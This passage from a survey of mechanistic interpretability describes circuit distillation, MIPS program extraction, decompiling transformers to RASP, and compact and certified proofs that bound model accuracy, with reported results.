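Matched heads did best on both tasks. Random pairs left the student worse than it had been before training, which shows that copying the wrong heads does harm but makes them less helpful as a control. The most useful comparison is with copying whole layers, which requires no pairing of heads. Matched heads beat it by only 3 points on one task and 2 on the other. The reported significance tests compare matched heads only with training on the teacher's answers.

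Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether the smaller student had taken on the teacher's mechanism for entity tracking. They used path patching to measure each head's importance, then compared paired heads in the student and teacher. The rank correlation was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone, and 0.55 after circuit distillation. In the teacher, certain heads attend to the object in the named box. In the corresponding student heads, the share of attention on that object was 37% before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% after circuit distillation.

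These tests are good evidence that the student learned some of the teacher's mechanism, since the loss did not directly reward either result. They also show how little of the mechanism a student learns when it trains only on the teacher's answers, even if it gets better at the task. But circuit distillation works only when researchers already know the teacher's circuit and the student has a weak version of the same ability. Wadhwa and colleagues still recommend ordinary distillation for making a small model that is good at many things.

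### Turning a network into a program

A student network is as hard to read as its teacher, but a program may not be. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, a method that automatically turns small networks into Python code. It uses recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state $h$:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

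MIPS searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. It then checks whether the hidden states fall into clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, MIPS turns $f$ and $g$ into tables of which cluster follows which and searches for the shortest formulas that produce those tables.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry. The program takes the next digit of each number and the carried digit. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two are. This is the method children learn for adding in columns. The researchers also used a program-checking tool to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing a network on examples could not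 have shown.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of inputs and outputs and asked it to write a program. It solved 30 tasks but failed 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, and today's models are much better programmers, so those 13 failures are weak evidence of what a language model could do now. But a program written from examples shows only how the task *can* be done, whereas the variables in a MIPS program correspond to states that the network really enters.

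Even so, the correspondence holds only between steps. Within a step, MIPS looks for the shortest formula that gives the right next state, but the network may calculate that state differently. MIPS fails when the hidden states are too noisy to form clean clusters, or when the network stores a continuous quantity.

A correct program can also be unreadable. One network learned to add the last five numbers in a list. When MIPS did not simplify the network's weights, it produced code that began with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and mixed five variables together at every step. When it did simplify them, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs work, but only the second makes it obvious what the network does. The argument from compression likewise requires a description that is short for a human reader.

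Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended program extraction to small transformers similar to GPT-2. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues prove that such a transformer has an exactly equivalent program in their version of RASP if a linear formula can replace its rescaling steps. But the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so an exact translation does not by itself help anyone understand the model.

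They therefore remove the parts that hardly affect the output and replace matrices with simple operations such as "attend to the same token". They count the result as faithful if it makes all the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short programs for models that could handle longer inputs than they had trained on, including one that counts brackets. It did not work for models that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those models rely on more tangled mechanisms that no short program describes. Because the method can fail, its successes are more informative.

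### Scoring an account by the proof it permits

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests a mechanistic account of a model by using it to prove that the model is accurate. A good account should allow a short proof with a tight bound, one close to the model's real accuracy.

They trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. If the four numbers are 60, 58, 58 and 58, the 60 gets about 80% of the attention.

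A researcher who knows nothing about the mechanism can still prove the accuracy by trying all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. Knowing how the head works greatly reduces the number to test. Because the head's output is a weighted average, if the model still answers correctly when any single smaller number fills all the spare places in the list, it also does so when a mixture of smaller numbers fills them. The proof then only has to check sequences with at most three different values. A shorter proof also groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

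| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Sequences with at most three values | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Small numbers grouped together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The middle proof needs about four million times less calculation than trying every sequence, and guarantees nearly the same accuracy. The last column gives the number of free quantities the proof must still measure or check because the account doesn't explain them. Proofs that used more of the account were shorter but gave weaker guarantees.

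Better understanding also improved proofs of the same length. Gross and colleagues knew from their account of the model that some quantities hardly vary with certain inputs. Without a step that uses this fact, the shortest proof in the table would guarantee an accuracy of only 34.9%. Proofs that relied on a number's size to explain the attention pattern also guaranteed higher accuracy in models where size explained more of it.

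Wrong accounts should rarely score well on this test, which is a condition for good evidence under the likelihood-ratio argument. Each calculation gives a valid lower bound for any model of the same design, so a mistaken account leads to a weak guarantee, not a false one. Ordinary ablation of the unexplained parts can make an account look better than it should, but a proof has to assume that those parts take the worst possible values.

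Black-box testing guarantees accuracy only on the inputs tested. If a model gives the right answer on every sequence in a test covering a sixteenth of all sequences, it could still be wrong on all the rest, so its guaranteed accuracy is only 6.25%. General-purpose verification tools do read the weights, but according to Gross and colleagues, existing methods tend to become impractically slow or to cover only small changes to particular inputs.

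Random testing is enough to estimate a model's accuracy. If a model answers all 10,000 randomly chosen sequences correctly, its accuracy is above 99.97% with 95% confidence. That is a better figure than the short proofs provide, and it requires no understanding of the model. Compact proofs are useful for getting a guarantee instead of an estimate, and for testing the account of how the model works.

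Proofs can also help to choose between explanations of a network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied small networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering four objects. The paper turned its own explanation of these networks and an earlier one into proofs that bound the networks' accuracy, and its own gave shorter proofs with tighter bounds. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. For the rest, part of the mechanism presumably remains unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this kind of test because it scores an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

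### Proofs for larger models

Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because they could not feasibly try every sequence for longer lists. They had to write the proofs by hand for that one task, and they say the proofs gave no really new insights about the models. The greatest obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. When they simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

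*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens across layers. It tries to write the proofs automatically, using a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $e_l$ is the new error it adds. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and could double the existing error. After ten layers the bound is $0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) = 10.23$, about a thousand times the error from one layer. The real error may be tiny, but the proof cannot assume that.

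The paper applied the method to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were meaningful for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on this overlap. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the new crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. This result makes shorter proofs more plausible, but current crosscoders still leave too much error to guarantee anything about the full model.

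*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee in a larger model, GPT-2. It tries to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input persists when that input changes slightly. Such a proof would help show whether a finding holds for the model or only for the example studied. The bounds loosen as the model's vectors get longer, and the gap is 30.2 percentage points in one layer.
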